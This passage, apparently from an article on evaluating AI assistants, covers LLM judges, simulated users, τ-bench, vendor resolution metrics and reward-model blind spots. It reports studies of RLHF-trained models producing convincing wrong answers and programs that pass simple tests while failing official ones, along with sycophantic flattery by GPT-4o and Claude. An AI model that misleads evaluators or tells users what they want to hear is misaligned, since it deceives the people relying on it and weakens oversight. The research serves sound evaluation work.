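These are the rates Anthropic reported. The error rates are invented, and there may well be a real difference between the two kinds of task. But even a claim about which group did better requires the judge's errors to be similar in both groups or too small to explain the gap. To compare topics, languages or versions of an assistant, an evaluator should check a separate random sample from each.

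Changing the judge can have a similar effect on a trend. For its January report, Anthropic used a newer version of Claude as the judge than it had for the previous one. Anthropic says different models can produce different labels, although the effects tend to be modest. An evaluator who changes judges can have both grade the same conversations, and should measure the new judge's error rates before comparing its results with older ones.

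Some judges are too inaccurate for this correction to work. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge is equally likely to label a need "resolved" whether or not it was met, and the formula divides by zero. If the sum is just above 1, small errors in the estimates cause large changes in the result. The formula can also give an impossible answer. If the judge in the example labelled only 35% of needs "resolved", the corrected rate would be (0.35 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.50 = −10%. Chance can cause this in a small sample, but in a large sample it suggests that the judge's error rates have changed or that the original estimates were wrong.

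No calculation can reveal mistakes that the judge shares with the people who check it. Experts who read only the tenant's transcript might also label it "resolved", so the judge's label would count as correct. Suppose 50 of the 300 needs that the experts considered resolved had hidden problems like this. The true rate in the sample would be 250 / 500 = 50%, but the formula would still give 60%. To find those 50, someone would have to ask users about their circumstances and check the answers against a reliable source.

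## Checking outcomes against known answers and later events

Evidence from outside the conversation can reveal mistakes that don't show in the transcript, such as the tenant's wrong deadline. Researchers can give people questions with known answers, or use software to simulate users whose needs the researchers wrote. Companies can look at what customers did after the chat.

### Giving people a question with a known answer

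Suppose a researcher gives volunteers a card describing the tenant's situation: the flat was in Glasgow, the tenancy ended on 31 July, and the landlord never protected the deposit. Each volunteer talks to an assistant and then writes down the last day for claiming compensation. The correct answer is 31 October, and a date six years away is wrong even if the volunteer liked the conversation.

Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford used this design for medical questions. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), they gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten. Each person had to identify a condition that might be responsible and choose a course of action. They randomly assigned people either to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group that could use any source.

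| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The models nearly always named a relevant condition when they received the whole description, but 34.5% of the people who consulted them did. People with a model did no better than the control group on either question. The control group was needed to tell whether 34.5% was better than people would do without a model.

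*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared how often GPT-4o and the weaker Llama-3.1-8b answered questions correctly alone, how often people did so alone, and how often people did so with a model's help. The 396 questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The main experiment had 650 paid participants, who earned an extra 10 cents for each correct answer.

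When the models answered the full questions on their own, GPT-4o's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than Llama's. Among people using the models, the difference was 9 points if they went straight to the model and 5 points if they first tried the question themselves. A company that paid for the stronger model because of its test scores might therefore get much less benefit than it expected. The test scores were also a poor guide to which questions people would get right. Across questions, a model's accuracy on its own had a correlation of about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it.

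In just over 300 conversations, people using GPT-4o gave a wrong answer to a question that the model had answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own. GPT-4o gave no clear answer in 43% of these conversations and a wrong one in 21%, often after the user had asked a slightly different question or left out information that the problem required. In the other 36%, it gave the right answer but the person submitted a different one. An LLM judge would probably label that last group "resolved" because the correct answer is in the transcript, and only the person's submitted answer shows the error.

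The answers of participants who first tried a question themselves show whether the assistant helped. With its support, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers but changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. If those rates held for a group that started with 60% of answers right, the share would rise to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 76%. For a group that started with 90% right, it would fall to 86%. The rates probably vary with how much people know, but the calculation shows why accuracy with an assistant means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of similar people without one.

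This design comes closest to testing resolution as defined here, because it scores what the person knows at the end. However, participants received a need that somebody else had already put into words, so they started at Taylor's Q3. The card about the tenant has the same weakness. A volunteer who reads "Glasgow" on a short card may guess that it matters and mention it, but the real tenant had no such prompt. Adding irrelevant details to the card, such as the colour of the front door, would make the hint less obvious.

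Checking against known answers also works better for factual questions than for conversations in which users make a decision or explore a topic. Because researchers choose the questions, the results can't show what share of real users' needs an assistant resolves.

### Revealing a request piece by piece

Paying people to hold conversations is slow, so researchers often use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, used one to test what happens when a user doesn't say everything at once. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, mathematics, database queries and other tasks, and ran each conversation as follows:

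1. The researchers split the instruction into short pieces, each with one item of information. The first piece gives the general aim.
2. The simulator sends the first piece, and the assistant replies however it likes.
3. If the reply contains an attempt at an answer, software checks it, for example by running the code or comparing the number with the correct one.
4. The simulator sends at most one more piece per turn, reworded to fit the conversation.
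5. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or no pieces are left.

One instruction begins with the question "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The user later explains that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60. An assistant that answers at this point will say three hours. The last message adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, or eight an hour, so the right answer is 60 / (20 − 8) = 5 hours.

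Fifteen models scored 90% on average when they received the whole instruction at once, and 65% when it arrived in pieces. They kept about 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces in a single message, so rewording was not the main cause of the drop. The models tended to guess the missing details early and then rely on their own wrong answers. Their results also became much less consistent. Over ten runs of the same instruction, the gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores averaged about 50 points.

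These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the 25-point drop is not a reliable estimate for current assistants. *TurnWise* (2026) found that the newer GPT-5 Chat still did worse in longer conversations than in single exchanges. But *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training aimed at this weakness raised one small model's accuracy on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%.

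The simulation would almost completely miss the tenant's problem. "The flat is in Glasgow" would be one of the pieces, and the simulated tenant would eventually mention it whether or not the assistant asked. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations always end with enough information to solve the task, which is one reason they think the drop is larger in real use. The simulated user also never leaves after a plausible wrong answer but keeps supplying facts, and the assistant gets full credit if a later attempt is correct.

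In another respect, the simulation may be too harsh, since few people reveal one fact per message. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with the instruction split into larger pieces, and the two models they tested became unreliable even when it was split into only two.

### Checking what the assistant changed

When a customer wants something done, software can check whether the assistant did it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer from a written brief, and the assistant can look up and change records in a database.

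In one brief, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can't do both the return and the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The shop's rules don't allow both, so the assistant should process only the return.

The score is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

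score = database check × information check

The database check requires the final records to match the expected ones exactly. The information check requires the assistant's messages to contain certain text, in this case 54.04 and 41.64. An assistant that promises the refund but doesn't process it gets 0. Yao and colleagues point out that a score of 1 doesn't guarantee good service, because the assistant might have made the return without asking the customer to confirm it.

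They also measure consistency with pass^k, the probability that an assistant succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose k of all the runs:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

An assistant that succeeds in six of eight runs has a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 15/28 (54%) and a pass^4 of 15/70 (21%). This matters to a company with thousands of customers who want the same thing, because the average doesn't show how much results vary by chance from run to run. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs of the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

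Scores have since risen so much that the developers have had to write harder tasks. In June 2025, Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, published a second version. Its new part has 114 telephone-support tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), and both the customer and the assistant have to use tools to fix the fault. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a top score of 99.3% for these tasks. A third version followed in March 2026. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* describes a bank whose assistant has to find the right rules among 698 documents before it acts. The best model at launch completed about 25% of the banking tasks, and only 40% when the researchers gave it the right documents. Qwen3.8 Max currently leads Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%.

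An assistant can therefore score 99% or 51% depending on which tasks it gets, and neither figure estimates how often it helps real customers. The scores also depend on the answer key. Sierra's 2026 release corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguous instructions in the older tasks. Outside auditors had found many of these problems.

A database check is of little use when the user only wants information, because no record changes. In the tenant's case, the information check could require the reply to contain "three months". But a reply that said "six years in England, three months in Scotland" would pass even if the tenant didn't realize which rule applied.

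### Do simulated users behave like people?

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the place of the simulated customers in all 165 original τ-bench tasks. The assistant, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better when most general-purpose language models played the customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

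The simulated customers made the work easier. Some of the differences between people and GPT-4o playing the same customers were large:

| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Trying another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers up front, while people might say only that they needed help with a return. But simulators can also understate the assistant's success. It succeeded less often with four models trained specially to imitate users or people than with real people, which the researchers attributed to the simulators' trouble following their instructions.

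In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that a simulator can get the average success rate roughly right and still be wrong about individual tasks. GPT-4o had attempted each shop task five times with a simulated customer. The researchers chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five, so its average success rate with the simulator was 50%. With participants from the United States, the average was 45.2%. But GPT-4o succeeded with people in 30.8% of conversations about the tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and in only 39.0% of those about the tasks it had completed 60% of the time.

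Part of the first difference is probably chance, since a task that fails five times in a row may succeed on the sixth. Chance is less likely to explain the second difference.

Changing only the model that played the customer raised the assistant's score across all 115 shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%, which is as large as many differences between competing assistants. Results also varied between groups of people. The assistant succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that a single simulated customer cannot reveal.

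A simulated user can also fail to follow its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tests whether simulated users leak information, invent facts or end the conversation too soon, any of which can change the task without changing how it is scored. Evaluators should check separately whether a simulated user behaves like a real one, because it may follow its instructions perfectly and still be far more patient than real customers.

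Making simulators more realistic has proved difficult. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect their findings about people. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Chang and colleagues had more success training a simulator on real conversations. Before training, it rarely reproduced people's mistakes and so greatly overestimated how many questions people would answer correctly. Training raised the correlation between its accuracy and people's from 0.41 to 0.63 for questions answered with GPT-4o.

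Simulated users are still useful for finding faults. They can repeat the same request hundreds of times, and a failure with a cooperative, well-informed simulated customer is a clear warning. But estimating the success rate for real users requires evidence from people.

### When the check and the customer disagree

The people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment also judged whether the assistant had completed the task. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check as successful, compared with 67% of those that passed. They rated the rest of the passing conversations as partly or completely unsuccessful. Their judgments therefore did not predict whether a conversation had passed, much like the ratings of customer-service conversations in Bodhwani and colleagues' study.

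These percentages also show that similar totals can hide differences in how individual conversations were judged. If the percentages apply to all the conversations with people, customers judged about 68% successful, close to the automatic check's 64%. Yet customers' judgments differed from the check's results for nearly half of the conversations.

The database check can be wrong. The version of τ-bench in this experiment had known errors in its tasks, and an exact match can reject another acceptable way to meet the request. A single pass or fail also doesn't show whether the assistant completed a request or correctly refused it. But customers can't see the database, so they may believe a refund has gone through when it hasn't. An evaluator has to read some of the conflicting cases and decide, for each, whether the customer or the answer key was wrong.

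### Confirmed and assumed resolution

Companies that run support chats have no known answers to check against, but they can see whether a customer asks for a human agent, replies with thanks or comes back. Some define resolution by these events because they charge for each resolved conversation.

Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution for its customer-service assistant, Fin. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that this fee applies to two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer responds to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after the answer without asking for more help. Sher says explicitly that a frustrated customer who leaves counts as an assumed resolution, although Fin is supposed to pass customers to a person when it detects frustration.

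A business can pay for a wrong answer under this rule even if its staff notice the mistake. In a February 2025 forum thread, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, bosbeest complained that staff had seen Fin give wrong answers and stepped in to correct them before customers could ask for a person. Intercom counted these chats as assumed resolutions. It would still do so under its current rules if the customer had received an answer from Fin and had not asked for further help.

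Zendesk, another supplier of support software, adds a check by a language model. Zendesk counts a chat as resolved after 72 hours without activity if the model finds that the bot's response was relevant. For assistants that answer support tickets, the model reads the text to verify that the customer's request was satisfactorily resolved, and Zendesk doesn't charge for conversations that fail this check. More recently, Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* introduced separate categories for "contained" and "verified" resolutions. A check like this should remove some obvious failures, but it has the usual limits of an LLM judge, and its own error rates need to be measured.

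A confirmed resolution is better evidence than an assumed one, but the tenant's "thanks, really clear" would count as confirmation.

### The same 1,000 chats under different definitions

Suppose a company's assistant handles 1,000 support chats, each about one problem. The company also tracks which customers contact it again about the same problem within 30 days, through any channel. All the numbers are invented.

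| How the chat ended | Chats | Customers who came back |
|---|---|---|
| The customer said the answer helped | 180 | 20 |
| The customer left after an answer | 470 | 120 |
| The assistant passed the customer to a person | 270 | Not counted |
| The customer left before getting an answer | 80 | Not counted |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **140** |

Of the 140 customers who came back, 50 returned to the same chat and 90 phoned, emailed or started a new one. The company could truthfully report any of these rates:

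| What counts as resolved | Chats | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed only | 180 | 18% |
| Confirmed or assumed | 650 | 65% |
| Confirmed or assumed, minus returns to the same chat | 600 | 60% |
| Confirmed or assumed, minus all returns | 510 | 51% |

Intercom's billing rule corresponds to the 60%, because it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. None of the four rates measures the share of customers who got correct and sufficient information. If experts contacted a random sample of the 510 and found that 70% had got such information, the estimate would be 357 chats, or about 36%.

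The rate also depends on whether the company divides by all its chats or only those the assistant took part in. If the assistant took part in 1,000 of 1,250 chats and resolved 650, it resolved 65% of its own chats but 52% of all chats. A published rate may also include outcomes that aren't resolutions. Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting* lists a separate "outcome rate", which includes cases where Fin follows the company's instructions and then hands the customer to a person. That may be good service, but the assistant hasn't resolved the problem by itself. The same page lists confirmed and assumed rates separately, so a business that uses Fin can publish both.

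Counting silent departures as successes creates bad incentives. If the company hid the button for reaching a person, and 100 of the 270 customers who would have used it gave up instead, the confirmed-or-assumed rate would rise from 65% to 75% even though the assistant had helped no additional customers.

The definition also favours guessing over asking. Under Intercom's rules, a chat counts as resolved if the assistant guesses what the customer meant and the customer leaves, but as abandoned if the assistant asks a clarifying question and the customer ignores it. An assistant that gave the tenant the English deadline would almost certainly be credited with a resolution, while one that asked where the flat was would risk losing that credit.

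### Customers who come back

Repeat contact can overturn an assumed success without a survey, but companies may miss much of it. An Intercom user pointed out in a forum post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (August 2026), that the billing correction catches only people who return to the same thread. Someone who finds that the answer doesn't work and emails three days later still counts as resolved. Another user claimed in the 2025 thread that Intercom also cancels the charge when a person speaks to staff on a different ticket within 24 hours, but Sher's current definition mentions only the same conversation.

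To catch these returns, a company has to link chats, emails and calls from the same customer and decide which concern the same problem, as researchers did with search logs. It also has to choose how long to wait. As with a follow-up survey, that depends on the problem. Seven days may be enough for a broken router, but a 30-day window would almost certainly end before anything went wrong for the tenant. A longer window catches failures that take longer to appear but also more unrelated contacts, so the company should set the window for each type of problem before it sees the results.

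Even with perfect records, tracking repeat contact reveals failures better than it proves success. Customers who don't return may have the answer, but they may also have asked a friend, paid for a replacement or moved to a competitor.

A transfer to a person shows that the assistant didn't finish the job, but the customer may still have had excellent service. If a customer needs a human and the assistant transfers them in its first reply, along with the details, the need may be resolved sooner than if the assistant had kept trying. A company can count such cases as resolved by the service as a whole but leave them out of the assistant's own resolution rate.

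Completed actions, such as a booking, a refund or a working internet connection, are the field's closest equivalent to τ-bench's database check. Checking them doesn't require the customer's opinion, and it can reveal when an assistant only claimed to have acted. The action must still match what the customer wanted. In the cab conversation from the Alexa research, the log would show a completed booking even though the user had cancelled the ride.

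For many questions, no such event occurs, or the assistant's operator can't see it. The tenant's late application would appear in the tribunal's records, perhaps years after the chat. If the tenant never applied, there would be no record, and the operator couldn't tell whether the tenant had missed the deadline, settled with the landlord or decided not to claim.

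## Failures that per-turn ratings and reward models miss

An evaluator who knows how some conversations turned out can check whether people or a reward model rated the replies in the failed ones highly. This gives the share of failures that the ratings missed, and reading those conversations helps explain why.

### Comparing ratings with outcomes

The comparison has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations, each with one need.
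2. Have people or a reward model score every reply without knowing how the conversation ended.
3. Have experts who haven't seen the scores label each need resolved or unresolved. They should check answers against reliable sources and contact users when the need is unclear.
4. Apply a rule, chosen in advance, for what counts as highly rated, such as an average of at least 4 out of 5.
5. Count the conversations in each combination of rating and outcome.

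An evaluator who did this for 1,000 conversations might get these invented results.

| | Need resolved | Need not resolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly rated | 520 | 180 | 700 |
| Not highly rated | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| **Total** | **600** | **400** | **1,000** |

In 180 conversations, the raters liked the replies but the assistant didn't resolve the user's need. These conversations make up 26% of the highly rated conversations and 45% of all the failures.

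The ratings still contain some information about outcomes. If they contained none, 40% of the highly rated conversations would have failed, as in the whole sample, which would be 280 conversations instead of 180. In Bodhwani and colleagues' study of customer service, the panel's ratings contained almost no information about outcomes, because the conversations it liked had failed about as often as the rest.

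The size of the cell depends on the cut-off. Suppose a cut-off at an average of 4.5 leaves only 400 highly rated conversations, 60 of them unresolved. The ratings would then miss far fewer failures, but 260 conversations that met the need would fall below the cut-off. Reporting the table for more than one cut-off is therefore worthwhile.

A reward model's scores have no natural cut-off for a high rating, and scores for replies to different messages may not be comparable. One solution is to rank each reply by score against nine other replies to the same message, and count it as highly rated if it is in the top three of the ten.

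Experts don't have to check all 1,000 conversations. If they checked a random 200 of the 700 highly rated ones and found 52 failures (26%), they would estimate 182 failures among the 700, with a margin of error of about 40. They would also need a sample from the other 300 to estimate what share of all failures the ratings missed.

### Five kinds of missed failure

The evaluator can then read the 180 conversations and sort them by cause of failure. A failure may have several causes, so a simple rule is to find the earliest reply that could have put the conversation right and classify the failure by what was wrong with that reply. The examples in this table are variations on the tenant's question about the deadline.

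| Cause | What the assistant might do | Why a rater might approve |
|---|---|---|
| No clarifying question | Gives the English deadline without asking where the flat is | The answer is correct if the flat is in England |
| Plausible error | Learns that the flat is in Glasgow and confidently gives a deadline of six months | The rater doesn't look up the law |
| Answer the user cannot apply | Gives the correct deadline but doesn't explain where or how to apply | Everything in the reply is true |
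| Effort pushed onto the user | Warns that the rules vary within the UK and tells the tenant to look them up | The reply sounds careful |
| Agreement in place of information | Confirms the tenant's belief that there are years left to claim | The tenant is pleased to be right |

Questions that need clarifying are common. Annotators had found more than one reading for about 56% of the questions in a collection of Google searches that Zhang and colleagues used. The ambiguous questions in their test had 3.7 answers on average. When they asked GPT-4 and Gemini a question about "football", each model assumed one meaning of the word and answered. A rater who made the same assumption would have no reason to object.

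Adding more raters doesn't necessarily help, because a majority can outvote the people for whom an answer is wrong. Suppose ten tenants ask about the deadline, nine in England and one in Scotland. Giving the English deadline immediately works for nine of them, while first asking where the flat is works for all ten. If each tenant saw how both conversations ended and preferred the shorter one when both worked, the immediate answer would win nine votes to one. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the share of users who got the right answer, so asking first would win 100% to 90%.

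A correct answer is no use to a user who doesn't recognize that it's correct. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, some people submitted a wrong answer even after GPT-4o had given them the right one. A rater who knew the answer would probably have approved GPT-4o's reply.

Ratings can also hide the effort of users who have to extract an answer bit by bit. Liu and colleagues labelled every follow-up message in a small sample of conversations. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback on the assistant's reply, as did 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards did. Most of this feedback asked the assistant to fix or add something. A few long conversations account for many of the later messages, and the definition of feedback was broad, but people in long conversations seem to spend much of their time trying to get answers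 fixed or completed. Refusals don't explain this, since they made up less than 3% of replies in a larger sample.

Someone who rates each reply separately may see only steady improvement. If three replies score 3, 4 and 5 because the user keeps supplying what is missing, the conversation averages 4 and counts as highly rated, even if the user gives up before getting the last detail.

### Errors that look right

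Training an assistant on ratings can increase the number of missed failures, for example if it makes the wrong answers in 100 of the low-rated failures more convincing but corrects none of them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations highly rated | 70% | 80% |
| Needs resolved | 60% | 60% |
| Failures that were highly rated | 45% | 70% |

A developer who looked only at the ratings would see a ten-point improvement.

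Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported this pattern in an experiment with two small language models. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a reward based on people's judgments.) One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Wen and colleagues trained the first model with two reward models, one general and one specific to the task. They rewarded the second for passing each program's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

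They then paid 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. They paid more for correct judgments.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
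| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three cases. The judges did not become careless, since after training they still used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs.

After training, the first model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. The second wrote programs that were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the first test a student tried.

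There is good reason to doubt the size of these effects. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, although the average passage had about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could score an argument only on how right it sounded.

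Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but left out the missing text again, it did little better than guessing after training, so most of the improvement came from the passage. They did not repeat the human judgments. They also found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

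A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that cutting long texts is common in training, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check a long article. The second argument is reasonable for many information needs, since the tenant did not have the text of Scottish housing law either. The experiment is best read as a warning about training with raters who cannot check the answer, and it is a poor guide to how much a typical developer's training misleads people.

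### Agreement in place of information

A user can also approve a reply because it agrees with them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

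Automated tests of the update had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement in its release process, and it released the update because users had responded positively.

The user trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, none of which shows whether people ended up with correct information. OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the problem. But the episode shows that users' ratings can favour a version that its developer soon considers worse.

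In its earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users later discover that the assistant was wrong, but not when they never find out.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's assistant Claude, provides some evidence on both situations. It used a language model to look for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic reports that severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type.

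The risk to beliefs is the closest of the three to an unresolved information need. It came mostly from Claude endorsing what users already thought, and only rarely from outright invention. For example, a user might ask whether their partner is manipulative, and Claude might say yes after hearing only one side. Users rarely tested what Claude told them, and the risk grew over the course of most of these conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mainly examine single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over several.

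To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They compared the share of thumbs up for these conversations with the average for the whole set.

| What could be distorted | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
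| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The low ratings in the last column partly result from the method. User regret, for example over sending a message that Claude had drafted, was one sign of a distorted action, and people who regret an outcome are less likely to give it a thumbs up. The result for beliefs matters more here because users who had apparently adopted a false belief, and sometimes acted on it, still rated the conversation well. Asking them again later might not have revealed the problem.

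These ratings apply to whole conversations, so they can't show which replies users liked. The researchers also don't know how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them, and people who leave thumbs ratings may not be typical. But if users generally noticed and disliked this kind of agreement, their ratings would probably have been lower than average.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model, which they call a preference model. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited Claude to confirm a doubtful claim or make a personal decision for the user, and generated 32 replies to each. Another version of Claude labelled replies that did either as "disempowering". The researchers then used the reward model to pick the best reply from batches of different sizes.

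If the reward model penalized disempowering replies, larger batches should have helped it avoid them. For example, if half of all replies were disempowering, a model that always avoided them would choose one from a batch of four only when all four were disempowering, or about 6% of the time. A model that ignored the difference would choose one 50% of the time, whatever the batch size. The real reward model behaved much more like the one that ignored the difference, and choosing from more replies did not substantially change the rate.

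The reward model did not clearly favour disempowering replies, which is better than users' ratings would suggest. But using it to select replies would hardly reduce the number of disempowering ones. Noisy labels may have hidden a small effect, and the conversations were designed to cause trouble, so the result may not hold for ordinary requests.

### Choosing the reply that doesn't fix the problem

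Developers often compare replies by asking an LLM judge which is better. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested whether a judge recognizes a reply that fixes what a user had complained about. They used 1,000 complaints from real conversations and planted errors in 2,000 replies to difficult questions about subjects such as programming and mathematics. Some errors swapped a cause with its effect or left out an essential detail. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts lost the word that limited it to inactive ones, so it would delete every account.

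The test had three steps:

1. A language model revised each faulty reply twice, once with the user's feedback and once without. The feedback on the planted errors was simulated.
2. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the feedback and decided whether each revision had fixed the problem.
3. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback, and chose the better one or called a tie.

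The researchers repeated this with revisions written by a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a smaller one, Qwen3-8B. The last column covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not.

| Faulty replies | Model revising them | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the only working fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Larger | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
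| Real conversations | Smaller | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |
| Planted errors | Larger | 86% | 96% | 55% of 205 |
| Planted errors | Smaller | 49% | 81% | 81% of 574 |

(For the smaller model and planted errors, the text of the paper gives 43% and 78% instead of the 49% and 81% in its tables.)

Feedback helped the models fix problems. Even just "wrong" raised the smaller model's success on planted errors from 49% to about 60%, although feedback that explained the solution helped much more. But in real conversations, the judge usually preferred the larger model's revision that left the problem in place. A developer who relied on this judge would conclude that the feedback had made the replies worse.

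The judge could recognize the planted errors when nothing else differed between two replies. It chose the original reply over a copy with the error added 97–99% of the time. Revisions differ in many other ways, and those written without feedback changed style more and content less. The researchers think the judge favored them for their better style.

Judges also seem to struggle with problems they could not have fixed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose the working fix 88% of the time for errors it could correct without feedback, and 72% for errors it could correct only with feedback. The judge was thus less reliable where the user's information is most valuable. The percentages in the table's last column are therefore not general error rates, because the researchers selected cases in which a model had failed to find the problem alone.

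The results for real conversations depend on labels that may be wrong. When people checked whether revisions had fixed the problem, their agreement with Gemini had a kappa of 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations. Some revisions labeled as working fixes in the real conversations may therefore not have worked, and the judge may have been right to reject them. The evidence from planted errors is firmer, and there the judge failed to choose the larger model's working fix 45% of the time, counting ties as failures.

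The study also leaves out many unspoken needs, because the researchers kept only feedback that would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. For example, they excluded feedback from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later explained that it had to be vegan. They would probably have excluded "No, I need the rule for Scotland" too. In such cases, a judge that hasn't seen the feedback is even less likely to choose the right reply, since nothing in the original request favours it.

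Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested LLM judges that follow written instructions, not reward models trained on preference ratings. Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that reward models have a similar problem. When their reward model was given only the original request, it usually gave higher scores to replies written without access to the user's complaint.

### What better-informed raters could catch

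Raters and reward models would probably miss fewer failures if they had more information. For example, Liu and colleagues' reward model compared failed replies with new ones that GPT-4o-mini had written using the user's complaint. It scored the new replies higher 61% of the time without the complaint in its input and 89% of the time with it.

However, users complain only after they notice that a reply has failed. Their complaints can help an evaluator measure past conversations, but they aren't available to a reward model that has to choose between new replies.

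Other kinds of information are available earlier. A rater with a reliable source can catch plausible errors, and Chandna and colleagues' results suggest that giving a reward model the source passage makes a big difference. Wen and colleagues also rewarded their models for being correct instead of seeming correct. The models then gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This approach takes a lot of work when someone has to establish the correct answer to each question first.

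Seeing the next turn helps with clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues' method improved the answers and also made models about 3% more accurate at deciding whether to ask a question.

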